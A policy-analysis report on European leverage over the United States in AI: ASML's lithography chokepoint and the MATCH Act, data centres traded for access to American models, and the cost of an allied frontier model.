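Dylan, who used to lead policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, interviewed senior former American and Dutch officials involved in talks about selling DUV immersion machines to China. EUV machines already could not be sold there, because the Dutch government had withdrawn their export licence in 2019, after then prime minister Mark Rutte visited the White House.

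| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Washington restricts exports of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment and urges allies to follow |
| January 2023 | President Biden raises DUV machines with Rutte, and the two governments reach an unpublished deal |
| June 2023 | The Netherlands requires licences for ASML's most advanced DUV immersion machines |
| September 2023 | The Netherlands issues licences that let ASML go on shipping them to China until January 2024 |
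| October 2023 | Washington claims authority over older ASML machines with any American content, if they are bound for advanced chip production |
| January 2024 | The Netherlands revokes licences for two advanced models |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands adopts its own controls on the older machines, so the American claim no longer applies |
| December 2024 | Washington uses the foreign direct product rule to control re-exports of ASML machines from third countries |

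Some of this looks like Dutch leverage. The United States restricted its own companies first, which hurt the toolmaker Lam Research in particular, and the American official Alan Estevez called this a "down payment" to allies. The Dutch then took five months to act on the January deal and let ASML keep shipping afterwards. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023, and 37 DUV machines reportedly went there in October and November 2023. Even the American claim of October 2023 was useful to the Dutch government, which could tell China that the Dutch had no choice.

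The interviews are evidence against most of this. The Americans would not have restricted their own exports unless they expected this to slow Chinese chipmaking. The two governments had agreed on the timetable in advance, so the five months were not a Dutch victory. The Hague revoked the licences soon after Washington discovered how many machines ASML was shipping. ASML and the Dutch government did not always act together either. The size of the shipments surprised Dutch officials, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded the company's chief executive in person.

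One former American official called the foreign direct product rule a "pistol on the table". When Dylan asked former American officials why Washington had not used the rule sooner, their main reason was that the Biden administration valued its alliances. Some also worried that foreign companies would redesign their products without American parts. None mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation. Many thought in hindsight that they should have moved faster.

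This is useful evidence, but Dylan does not state how many people gave these answers, and former officials may prefer to remember acting out of friendship. The Netherlands never threatened to withhold machines from American customers, so we cannot tell from the talks what such a threat would have achieved. The talks do suggest that owning the monopoly was not enough to make Washington worry about such a threat. American restraint toward the Dutch is a poor basis for planning because it depended on a president who cared about allies.

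### Three conditions for usable leverage

Dylan concludes that a middle power can use a chokepoint only under three conditions:

1. Leading powers cannot easily find a substitute for the asset.
2. Losing it would cost the leading power more than it would cost the middle power.
3. The middle power can withstand escalation, in the same field or another, for as long as it needs to.

ASML meets the first condition for EUV machines, although the machines already in factories would keep running if new deliveries stopped. ASML makes about 70 EUV machines a year, so a halt would limit the growth of chip production before it reduced current output. Withdrawing service would work faster. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that some experts expect restricted tools in China to fail within a year without service. It also gives two reasons to doubt this: most of the engineers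 who service the tools are Chinese and could carry on under another employer, and unauthorised vendors sell some of the parts. ASML's large American workforce might likewise keep machines in the United States running if ASML withdrew service there.

The second condition is harder to judge. Losing new EUV machines would badly hurt American AI companies, which want ever more chips. But TSMC makes most of those chips, so the Netherlands would have to stop ASML from selling to its largest customer. That would hurt everyone who buys from TSMC, including Europeans. It could also hurt ASML's suppliers, which received €16 billion from the company in 2024 and are mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU. Dylan expects "mutually assured destruction at best".

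Even if America would lose more, Washington might not believe the threat. Suppose, for illustration, that a halt would do 100 units of harm to the United States and 30 to the Netherlands. The Dutch would do better to give in to a demand that would do them 10 units of harm, and Washington would know this. They would do better to carry out the threat if the demand would do them 50. ASML may therefore offer some protection against an extreme demand, such as the demand for control of the company in Europe 2031, but be nearly useless in a dispute over sales to China. Washington could therefore still make several small demands in a row.

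American retaliation would add to the 30, and here the Netherlands clearly fails the third condition. Washington could stop Cymer's light sources from leaving San Diego, and ASML could not finish its machines without them. Washington could then retaliate in defence, cloud services and energy, where Europe also depends on the United States. One former official told Dylan that in a cycle of tit for tat "it's hard to see the Dutch winning out".

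China has no comparable hold over ASML's parts, and it is further behind in EUV than in almost any other technology. But the Netherlands has blocked EUV exports to China since 2019, largely at American request, so Europe can no longer threaten to cut them off. It could still stop selling and servicing the DUV machines it allows China to buy, but that would invite economic retaliation and give Chinese chipmakers more reason to buy domestic tools. SMIC already makes 7-nanometre chips on DUV machines by printing each layer in several passes.

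### The MATCH Act

The US Congress is considering a bill that would further reduce the Dutch government's leverage over China. Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in both chambers on 2 April 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) announced the committee's approval of the bill on 22 April.

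The version offered to that committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), gives American diplomats 240 days to persuade allies to match US controls, with one possible extension of 60 days. ChinaTalk and Casteels both describe a deadline of 150 days. If an ally has not complied by then, the Commerce Department must impose the controls itself:

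- It must require licences for key equipment going anywhere in China, and normally refuse them. Existing factories that belong to foreign companies are exempt.
- It must require licences for servicing equipment in advanced Chinese factories. Servicing includes training and remote software updates.
- It must apply the rules to foreign machines with any controlled American content.

The department would also send equipment makers "is informed" letters, the same kind of letter it used against Anthropic in June. If an ally later relaxed its controls, the department would have to restore the American ones within 60 days. The law would expire after five years.

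The bill's test for key equipment is close to Dylan's first condition. The test covers tools that no "country of concern", such as China, makes in high volume and to the standard of the market leader. American agencies would list each year the assets that make allies indispensable to China, and Washington would decide whether China could buy them. Davidson's suggestion that middle powers threaten to sell to China would then require ASML to break American law.

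Supporters of the bill reasonably complain that American toolmakers may not service advanced Chinese factories, while ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that favours the bill, argues that restrictions work only if countries impose them together, and that no country wants to be the first to give up the Chinese market. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says the law would speed up China's development of competing machines. Dassen has sales to protect, and the article appeared in a Chinese state newspaper, but former American officials had a similar worry about American parts.

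The dispute intensified in June. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML executives that an EUV machine could be operating in China. ASML denied it, saying it has never shipped one there and can trace every installed machine through remote monitoring. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that a few days later the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was in Washington to lobby against the bill and to bring the Netherlands into Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain alliance.

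By October the bill put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The bill's supporters planned to attach it to the annual defence bill. Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China* (2026) reports that Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", but that the cabinet was preparing for the bill to pass. On 8 December IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Democratic senator Ruben Gallego considered the bill too broad and thought it might slip to the following year. Sjoerdsma was due back in Washington that week.

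So far the Dutch have lobbied, protested and joined an American alliance, but there is no report that they have threatened to withhold machines. If the bill is delayed, Dutch persuasion may deserve some credit, but Gallego said he objected to the bill's breadth, and he still expected enough support for further restrictions. ASML can also bear losing Chinese sales better than before. It expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, down from Manufacturing Dive's figure of about 30 per cent for 2025, and its third-quarter sales reached a record €11.7 billion. The Netherlands would therefore lose less by giving in, which makes a Dutch threat less believable.

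### Who in Europe would decide

Export control is mainly a national power in the EU. The Union has common rules for goods with both civilian and military uses, but national governments issue the licences, and the EU has limited oversight. The Dutch cabinet, which answers to Dutch voters, therefore controls Europe's chokepoint. As Casteels points out, the US government prefers to negotiate with one national government at a time.

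This matters most when Washington treats some European countries differently from others. In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted AI chip exports to 18 EU member states. The EU's response was muted, and the restrictions ended only because President Trump later withdrew them. Using ASML to fight the restrictions would have put Dutch jobs at risk partly for the benefit of other countries. ECFR's *Why the EU needs an AI foreign policy*, which favours using such leverage, concedes that member states may be unwilling to use lithography because of the cost to the Netherlands.

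A government also needs the company's cooperation. In June 2026, the European Commission proposed a second Chips Act, which would let it coordinate supplies in a shortage. According to Blackman in *ASML’s warning for Europe*, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, objected that no region controls enough of the supply chain to direct it. Fouquet has a commercial interest in keeping officials from interfering with ASML's orders. But if the company's managers resist even coordination during a shortage, they are unlikely to help with a much riskier confrontation.

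### The case for being indispensable

Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk of the Brussels think tank Bruegel defend what Casteels calls "sovereignty through indispensability". According to Casteels, they argue that Washington needs Dutch help to keep advanced lithography out of China, and that this need gives the Dutch leverage. The argument has some merit, since Washington spent two years seeking agreement on controls it could have imposed. Washington can also order a shipment stopped more easily than it can make a foreign company share what it knows about Chinese factories. This leverage comes from cooperating, so it is better suited to asking for something in return than to making threats.

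ECFR, a European foreign-policy think tank, wants the EU to combine lithography with its industrial data and manufacturing. In return, Europe could ask for compute, access to the best models, joint production of automated systems, or signatures on the EU's code of practice for AI developers. Industrial data and manufacturing are not chokepoints in Dylan's sense, since many companies own them and American firms can find data and factories elsewhere. They could still help, because they allow smaller threats. In the example above, the Dutch would not stop ASML's deliveries, because they would lose 30 by doing so and only 10 by accepting the demand. A threat to restrict data would be believable if Europe lost only 5 by carrying it out, provided that the restriction hurt American companies enough to matter.

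Access to the European market could work the same way. Negele and colleagues note that the EU was America's largest trading partner in 2024, with $976 billion in trade, and that AI companies will need foreign customers to recover the cost of training. Market access gives Europe less leverage when compute is scarce and those companies can sell everything at home. Assets held by several countries might provide even more leverage, and Japan, whose toolmakers the MATCH Act would also affect, is an obvious partner.

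Europe has resisted American export law before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk expects less resistance to the MATCH Act, because the pipeline mattered to Europe's energy security while the act threatens particular companies' profits, and because the Dutch and Japanese already accept some American authority over chip tools. Resistance would also be harder in practice, because the Dutch government could order ASML to keep selling but could not compel shipments of light sources from San Diego.

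Rising demand for chips should make ASML more important. Dylan expects it to become a key bottleneck for AI, with room to charge much more for its machines. A delay in deliveries would then cost American companies more, which helps meet the second condition but does little for the third. ASML's greater importance also gives Washington more reason to seek control of the company or fund a rival. Higher prices, however, would bring Europe money without a threat.

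### A checklist for any claimed chokepoint

1. **What would stop, and how soon?** Customers with stocks or installed machines may not feel a halt for months. Spare parts and servicing usually matter sooner.
2. **Who else could supply it?** The answer may differ for the United States and China, and a halt will encourage both to find alternatives.
3. **Whose parts, software and licences does it need?** If the target can block production, Europe has at best half a chokepoint.
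4. **Who can order the halt?** That may be one national government, and the company may resist.
5. **Who would pay for it at home?** A country will not bear the cost for long if others get most of the benefit.
6. **What demand is it meant to resist?** If giving in is cheaper than carrying out the threat, the other side will probably not believe it.
7. **What is the worst reply, in any field, and how long could Europe endure it?** An answer in months is more useful than a general assurance of resolve.
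8. **Has it ever changed a decision?** Look for someone on the other side who admits to having held back because of it.

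## Pricing data centres traded for access to American models

Europe could offer data centres to American AI companies, which want more compute than they can get. If European countries supplied the land, permits and electricity, those companies might promise in return to keep selling Europeans their best models. Unlike withholding ASML's machines, such an offer wouldn't invite retaliation.

### What each side would give

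In a compute-for-access deal, a country hosts data centres for foreign AI companies in return for guaranteed use of their models. In a June 2026 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Anton Leicht described how one might work. The host country would help a company meet the demand for inference. The company would promise "access parity" in writing, so that any model it sold to American businesses would also go on sale in the host country.

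The companies need more data centre capacity. In May 2026 Anthropic took all the capacity of a SpaceX data centre in Memphis originally intended for xAI, a direct competitor, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Anthropic taps SpaceX data centre in bid to meet AI demand* (2026). Leicht thinks the companies would also like to depend less on one country's politics, including local opposition to data centres in the United States. But speed matters most. His benchmark for a large data centre is 18 to 24 months, and he thinks a country that offered a gigawatt in one to two years could probably get parity in return. If a site takes four years, the companies can't wait for it.

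Nobody had a guarantee of access to American models in return for hosting data centres when Leicht gave the interview. The United Arab Emirates had struggled to get American chips at all, so it was in no position to ask for more. Norway negotiated its part of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, before access to models became an urgent worry. OpenAI has since partly withdrawn, leaving Microsoft to build there. The case for these deals therefore rests on the incentives companies should have, since none has yet had to keep such a promise under pressure.

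Parity would also cover only models on general sale. Leicht expects hosting data centres to help a little with access to restricted models such as Mythos, but thinks the host would mainly have to meet American security standards, including on its companies' ties to China. Hosting a few gigawatts of data centres in Portugal would probably not have given the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 any sooner.

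### Why Leicht would sign with companies

Leicht would rather make these deals with companies than with the US government. His main example is the Technology Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States, which included data centres. The deal stalled after Washington brought food safety standards into the talks in December 2025. A government can hold up a technology agreement over an unrelated dispute, but a cloud company has little reason to do so.

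The same example also counts against his argument, because OpenAI pulled back from its British Stargate project, citing copyright rules and energy prices. Companies can break promises too, and when they do so for commercial reasons, the host country cannot appeal to an alliance.

Leicht's more important argument is about lobbying. If Washington planned to keep new models from foreigners, Anthropic and Nvidia would have contracts and expensive machines in Europe to protect. They could ask for an exemption for countries that host their data centres, and officials might listen to them more readily than to a European ambassador. Leicht says narrow exemptions for allies are fairly common, as long as someone involved in the discussions has a reason to ask for them.

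Tom Reed, who interviewed Leicht, doubted that this would work when it mattered most. Reed recalled a Wired report that Washington had imposed its June order partly because Anthropic gave a South Korean telecoms company access to Mythos. If so, Anthropic's foreign business helped cause the cut-off. Leicht replied that the order was irrelevant to parity, because Americans had lost Fable 5 as well. He also thinks that if any American firm can buy a model, security worries about it can't be very serious, so Washington would have little reason to deny it to allies.

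That reply is too reassuring, because the order applied only to foreigners. Americans lost the model because Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones. Washington had already issued a security order that treated allies worse than Americans, and the order covered a model on general sale. Leicht's deal looks like useful protection against commercial neglect, and perhaps against a careless rule that officials are willing to amend. It is much weaker protection against a government that thinks it is dealing with an emergency.

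### What the EU is already planning

The EU's own programmes would expand compute in Europe without securing any promise of access to American models. On 30 July 2026, the EU opened bidding for up to seven very large AI data centres, or gigafactories. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reports that the EU and its member states hope to provide more than €10 billion and attract another €20 billion from private investors. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Alina Maria Stan, 2026) reports that public bodies had committed only about €1 billion by then and that the chips would still be American. Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain are backing the largest sites (Haeck, 2026, *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*).

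Andrei Stan's *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație* (2026) reports that the Commission wants the gigafactories to be running by mid-2028. Capacity's *Inside Brussels’ blueprint to triple AI infrastructure across the EU* reported in April 2025 that the Commission planned to call for full proposals by the end of that year, but the call came seven months late.

The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), which the Commission proposed in June 2026, is broader. It aims to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years by speeding up permits and making land, energy and finance easier to get. The EU's plans also include four levels of sovereignty for public-sector cloud and AI, with stricter requirements for more sensitive uses, according to Science|Business.

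Kaltheuner objects that the tripling target does not specify what kind of data centre Europe should build. Ordinary cloud services, such as storing a company's invoices or running its website, use different and much cheaper hardware than the specialised chips that serve large AI models. Europe could therefore triple its capacity and still be unable to run many more frontier models, or spend heavily on AI chips and do little for the ordinary cloud services that its hospitals and ministries use every day.

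The most ambitious target comes from Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, who proposed on 30 November that Europe should have 15 per cent of the world's compute by 2030. The proposal is one of ten initiatives in a blueprint that the Commission has promised only to review (EUbusiness, *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth*, 2026). Snabe said Europe has 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026). The economist Philippe Aghion, the former commissioner Margrethe Vestager and others had set the same compute target in September (Stanciuc, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*, 2026). Europe 2031 allows one more year to reach it.

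### What 15 per cent means

Tripling Europe's share is much harder than tripling its capacity, because other regions are building too. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses a projection by the AI Futures Project that the world will have 300 gigawatts of AI compute in 2030, and extends it to 373 gigawatts in 2031. Europe should have about 2.3 gigawatts at the end of 2026, or roughly 5 per cent of the world total at that time. The table applies that forecast to each target.

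| Target or trend | Date | AI compute in Europe | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected now | End of 2026 | 2.3 GW | About 5% |
| AI compute triples, as CADA intends for data centres generally | 2031 | 7 GW | About 2% |
| Projects already announced | 2031 | 17 GW | Just under 5% |
| The envoy's target | 2030 | 45 GW | 15% |
| Europe 2031's target | 2031 | 55 GW | 15% |

If Europe only tripled its AI compute by 2031, its share would fall by more than half. Even the announced projects would only keep that share roughly constant, and the forecasters assume that developers will complete most of them. Reaching 15 per cent would take about 38 gigawatts more than anyone has announced. Leicht's *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* puts the Amazon campus that serves Anthropic at 2.2 gigawatts. Europe would need the equivalent of 25 such campuses in total for that 15 per cent share.

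To grow from 2.3 to 55 gigawatts in five years, capacity would have to increase by 89 per cent a year, nearly doubling annually. Meeting the envoy's earlier date would require it to more than double each year. At these steady rates, most of the capacity would be added near the end. On the five-year path, Europe would add 2 gigawatts in 2027 and 26 in 2031, the latter equivalent to a one-gigawatt site every two weeks.

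All this depends on a forecast of world compute that could easily be wrong. If the world builds only half as much, 15 per cent would be 28 gigawatts. A government that adopts a share as its target is promising to match other people's spending, whether or not that spending is sensible.

### Electricity, permits and money

Running 55 gigawatts of data centres continuously at full power for a year would use about 480 terawatt-hours, more than Germany's entire electricity consumption in 2024, as Kaltheuner points out. At 70 per cent of full power, they would use about 340 terawatt-hours. Even the expansion that Europe is already considering could add as much electricity demand as Spain's, according to Euronews' *Could Europe’s AI boom drive up your energy bills?* (2026).

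Permits and grid connections determine whether any of this is possible in time. If a site takes four years from signature to operation, companies would have to sign the last contracts for the envoy's target now, in December 2026. At Leicht's benchmark of 18 to 24 months, they could sign as late as the end of 2028 or mid-2029. Cutting the wait from four years to two would give Europe about two more years to negotiate, if the power stations and transmission lines were ready too.

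European companies also paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, according to Mario Draghi's 2024 report. Each extra €10 per megawatt-hour would add €4.8 billion a year to the bill for 480 terawatt-hours. For a single gigawatt site, a premium of €100 per megawatt-hour would come to almost €900 million a year.

The €100 premium would add roughly a fifth to two-fifths to the annual cost of a data centre's equipment. Kaltheuner cites estimates that $4 trillion to $8 trillion will go into AI infrastructure worldwide by 2031, which is $12 billion to $24 billion for each gigawatt of capacity that the forecasters expect the world to add. If the equipment lasts five years, that comes to $2.4 billion to $4.9 billion a year. A company desperate for compute might pay the premium to open a year earlier, since an unfinished site earns nothing. But OpenAI's retreat from Britain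 suggests that energy prices can still deter a company.

On the same estimates, 15 per cent of the world's spending would be $600 billion to $1.2 trillion. The gigafactory programme, if fully funded, would come to about $34 billion.

Leicht sees a realistic chance that Amazon or another large cloud company would pay for the buildings and chips. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* recommends special zones with simpler permits to attract private investment without much public spending. Kaltheuner expects the companies to want something in return. Chips are scarce, and a company that installs them in Europe cannot use them in Virginia or the Gulf. Europe is at a disadvantage on power prices, grid access and permits, so it would have to offer tax breaks, looser environmental rules or guaranteed electricity, as American states already do. It would also compete with Canada, Japan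 and the other countries it hopes to recruit as allies.

### Would the guarantee hold?

Kaltheuner's main objection is that Europe would be making all this effort to run American models on American infrastructure. The new data centres could in principle run any large model, but the plan's size reflects expected demand for the products of a few companies. Australia has had a similar debate, in which the United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* argues that the country confuses having data centres on its soil with sovereignty.

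Kaltheuner also uses events in the scenario to argue against it. In 2029, the US government rations AI and halves what American cloud companies may supply to most of Europe. The officials intend no betrayal and are making an ordinary decision because they don't have enough compute to go round. Kaltheuner thinks no legal guarantee could prevent such a decision, and a promise of access is worth little if the US keeps it only when it has compute to spare.

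This isn't quite a contradiction, because Juijn and colleagues describe a Europe that failed to build enough, and argue that Washington would hesitate to ration one that had built enough. Their forecasters write that a company or country would be reluctant to restrict a continent with half the world's compute. But the proposal is for 15 per cent, which would protect Europe a good deal less than half would.

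In the ambitious case, Europe's share of the world's compute rises to 15 per cent and the American share falls to about 61 per cent. If American companies used all the compute in both places, European sites would supply about a fifth of their total. With Europe at 5 per cent and the United States at 70 per cent, European sites would supply one-fifteenth. Losing a fifth of its compute during a shortage would hurt any AI company badly. A shortage therefore gives a country more leverage if it hosts data centres, but less if it can only threaten to close its market.

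However, Washington could bar European customers and leave the machines in Europe running. A data centre near Marseille can serve users in Chicago almost as well as one in Ohio can. Hosting therefore gives Europe a threat of its own only if a European government can stop the machines from serving foreign users, or take them over. Juijn and colleagues want the infrastructure to stay "under European jurisdiction", but the value of that condition depends largely on whether it gives governments these powers in practice.

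If a government did have the power to shut down the data centres, its threat to do so would be more credible than a threat to halt ASML's exports. If Europe had already lost access to the models, it would give up little more than rent and tax by switching off the machines. The threat would be less credible against a milder restriction, such as Washington halving Europe's allocation, because Europe would lose the remaining half in a shutdown. Washington could also refuse to export replacement chips, which would weaken Europe's leverage as the equipment aged, and it could retaliate over defence or trade. Fifteen per cent therefore looks like decent protection against a complete cut-off but not against gradual restrictions.

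Supporters of the build-out have another reply that doesn't depend on threats. If European companies use AI widely and become more productive, Europe will be richer and therefore harder to coerce. American companies can profit from this without Europeans losing.

Kaltheuner thinks the deal could disappoint whichever way the market develops. If models become interchangeable, competition will make them cheap, and Europe will have paid heavily for access it would have had anyway. If the companies instead build AI "digital workers" so deeply into their customers' operations that leaving becomes impractical, the whole of Europe could be locked in. She gives less attention to a better case, in which several companies sell excellent models worth paying for and customers can still switch between them. The supporters' reply depends on that case, so a deal should try to bring it about.

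### Costs that have already appeared

Europe has signed no such deal, but its effort to attract data centres has already had drawbacks, including secrecy about their environmental effects. According to *Revealed*, an article by Schmidt and Joyner (2026) for the journalists' group Investigate Europe, Microsoft, Amazon and others successfully lobbied the Commission to keep environmental data about individual sites confidential. Reporters in 12 countries then spent a year estimating the figures from planning documents, company statements and satellite images. They put the current emissions of Europe's data centres at 17 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year. Authorities hold better data, but people who live beside a site can't see it.

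Environmental demands also seem to be softening. The April 2025 plan would have required the largest new projects to be sustainable, particularly in their energy and water use. In June 2026 the energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, still wanted companies to support clean power and reuse waste heat, but a dispute over nuclear energy had delayed the EU's sustainability label (Alina Maria Stan, *EU tells Big Tech*, 2026). By November the Commission was preparing a voluntary agreement with no new compulsory green commitments, according to a leaked draft described in Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026). These are different instruments and the last is only a draft, so they are evidence of a trend more than of a repeal.

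The EU has also loosened its digital rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to laws on data, privacy and AI, including a delay to the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. Critics see the influence of American technology companies, which lobbied hard in Brussels, and of American diplomats, who called for a suspension of the AI Act. Others say the changes to the AI rules were slight, and that faster permits for data centres are a separate matter in which the US government has shown little interest.

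The Omnibus is evidence that fear of falling behind can weaken European rules, but it is poor evidence about compute-for-access deals, since the Commission proposed it without one. The British talks are a better warning, because the American government used a technology agreement to reopen an unrelated standard. A European country that depended on such an agreement would find it harder to refuse a similar demand.

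### Costs that people fear

The largest environmental figures are projections. Schmidt and Joyner calculate that emissions would rise to around 130 million tonnes a year if developers built the roughly 800 planned centres at full capacity, and that data centres' electricity use could rise tenfold. Hundreds of the sites are in places already short of water. The journalists think developers are unlikely to complete every project, and emissions would also depend on how much clean power Europe adds.

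Hale (2026) warns in *Data center boom across Europe could well lead to higher electricity prices* that households may also pay more for electricity. It remains unclear how much more they would pay, or who should pay for the new power lines. The campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels complains in its report on CADA, *Big tech/big threat* (2026), that nobody has fully assessed the economic effects of the tripling target or who would bear the costs, which is a serious gap for a programme of this size.

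Labour standards are harder to connect to data centres. Kaltheuner regards the Danish-style reforms that Juijn and colleagues recommend as a loosening of hard-won protections. But a government could host data centres without changing its labour law, so that loosening would come from the wider programme. Developers in a hurry might still seek exemptions from ordinary construction rules, as they do from environmental rules.

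The fear for democracy is that governments will treat AI as a permanent emergency. Kaltheuner has heard policymakers compare AI to Covid-19, when they also had to act before they knew enough. She thinks the comparison is wrong because the case for emergency spending on AI rests on disputed guesses about technology and geopolitics, and because voters who object to the plan are not simply badly informed. If governments spent billions and got nothing, voters would trust them even less. So far, though, the EU is following its ordinary procedures. CADA has to pass through the European Parliament, where Alexandra Geese, a member working on it, has accused the Commission of sacrificing its climate goals to the industry.

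Europe is already locked in to a few American cloud providers, and a large build-out with the same companies could deepen that dependence. Many of the hopes in Europe 2031 depend on European robotics firms. These firms might then train and run their systems on servers owned by Amazon, a competitor that operates more than a million industrial robots. European cloud companies also can't justify buying AI hardware without customers, and customers go to the hyperscalers, which already have it.

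Public money could help break that circle, for example through government contracts to run open-weight models on European clouds. Money spent on attracting American data centres isn't available for this. If the American companies pay for everything themselves, the greater sacrifice may be electricity, because a grid connection that serves a data centre can't also serve a steelworks that needs power to stop burning coal.

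### Terms that would make a deal safer

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht advises governments to be clear about whether they fear higher prices, reduced supply or a complete cut-off, because the remedies differ. Having a choice of suppliers helps against high prices. Reduced supply is harder to prevent, since nobody can stockpile AI, and a supplier can always claim a technical problem that the contract doesn't cover. He argues that a country would be "broke by the time wartime comes around" if it ran its whole economy on its own models and machines as a precaution, and he thinks no affordable arrangement removes the danger of a cut-off entirely.

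The following table combines his remedies with others that follow from the costs above.

| Term | What it would help with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Any model sold to American businesses goes on sale in Europe at the same time and on similar terms | Delay and commercial neglect | A US order can override it, and restricted models are outside it |
| European customers get a fixed share of the hosted compute during a shortage | Reduced supply | The company may claim technical limits, or Washington may withhold the model |
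| Sites can run models from several developers, and customers can move their work between them | Higher prices and lock-in | The developers may all be American and subject to the same order |
| A European authority can take over the machines if access ends | A complete cut-off | Without the American weights, the machines can run only other models, and replacement chips may not arrive |
| Defence and other critical services use separate, secure European sites | A cut-off in an emergency | These sites are expensive, and still need a developer's permission to run its models |
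| Land and power become available in stages, as the company delivers access | Paying for a promise that fails | Stages slow construction, and finished power lines are hard to put to other uses |
| The company pays for new clean power and grid connections, and publishes each site's energy and water use | Higher bills, emissions and secrecy | Builders and grid equipment are scarce, so other projects may still wait |

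The right to take over a site is the most valuable of these against Washington, and probably the hardest to get. In March 2026, 25 chief executives of European cloud companies made a related request to the Commission for ownership and "effective control" requirements like those of the European Defence Fund, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (2026). Their companies have a commercial interest in rules that exclude American competitors. A rule strict enough to remove all American control might also exclude the American companies, which would remove the reason for the deal.

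A milder version would leave ownership with the American company but give the host a legal right to redirect the computing capacity to European customers if access to American models stopped. The company would charge something for that risk. It might still accept these terms while compute is as scarce as it was when Anthropic rented a whole data centre in Memphis, but it would probably be much less willing once it has enough. A first contract for one gigawatt would show which terms a company will sign, before European governments promise it electricity for another forty gigawatts.

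## Comparing a European frontier model with models behind the frontier

If Washington cut Europe off from American AI, a European government that had taken over an American-owned data centre would still need a model to run in it. Europe and its allies could build one as good as the best American models. Europeans could instead train weaker models, adapt models published by other developers, and run them on hardware in Europe.

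### The $500 billion project

Leicht's *The Moonshot*, written days after the American order of June 2026, contains the most detailed plan for an allied frontier model. He estimates that the plan would cost roughly $500 billion over four years, and he doesn't expect it to happen.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Measures to keep voters and industries on side | $80 billion |
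| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Computing power to use until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| American coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

The items in Leicht's estimate add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. He warns that his numbers might be off by a lot, and some are loose. For example, he allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at his rate of $5–8 million a year they would cost at most $4.8 billion over four years. The total depends mostly on the chips and data centres, which would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts, more than twice what all of Europe's AI compute draws now. His price of about $50 billion per gigawatt is two to four times what the worldwide investment estimates cited by Kaltheuner imply, partly because he adds a premium for inexperience and a tight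 market.

The project's price has probably risen since June. Leicht budgeted $25 billion to buy roughly half of the AI companies in the participating countries, but Mistral alone is now worth more than €21 billion. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he said a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion, because fewer chips would be left to buy, American laboratories would be further ahead, and Washington would be more alert to the threat. Those six months have passed, so by his estimate the project now costs $600 billion.

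Member governments would pay in at the start and be unable to withdraw their money. The laboratory would work like a private company, with about seven founders and 3,000 staff, many of them hired from American laboratories. Leicht calls this hiring a mostly legal form of industrial espionage, since researchers bring their old employer's methods with them. Each government would appoint a senior political figure, a "czar", to deal with the laboratory, and would otherwise leave it alone. This may be the fastest way to build a frontier model, but it would give a few founders control of an extremely powerful system, so Europe would need safeguards against its own laboratory too.

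*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) cites CERN and Airbus as precedents for such a partnership. Both show that governments can share the cost and ownership of large technical ventures. But an airliner sells for decades, while Leicht thinks reaching the frontier would help for about three months unless the laboratory kept spending. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, five American technology companies will put more than $700 billion into capital investments in 2026 alone. The project would spend about $125 billion a year. Leicht calls such comparisons misleading because those companies also need computing power to serve billions of users.

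### Getting past Washington

A European frontier model project would aim to end Europe's dependence on the United States, but at first it would depend heavily on American technology. It would need Nvidia's chips throughout, and it would need American coding agents, which write and test software largely by themselves, until it had built its own. The US government could withhold both, and it could also impose tariffs, stop sharing intelligence or reduce its support for European security.

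Leicht expects Washington to object if it takes the project seriously. Washington had just decided that Fable 5 was too dangerous for foreigners, so it would hardly want to sell them the chips to build an equivalent. Chip sales to China are a poor precedent for Europe. Some American officials favour those sales because a ban would push China to make its own chips, but Europe couldn't make its own within five years.

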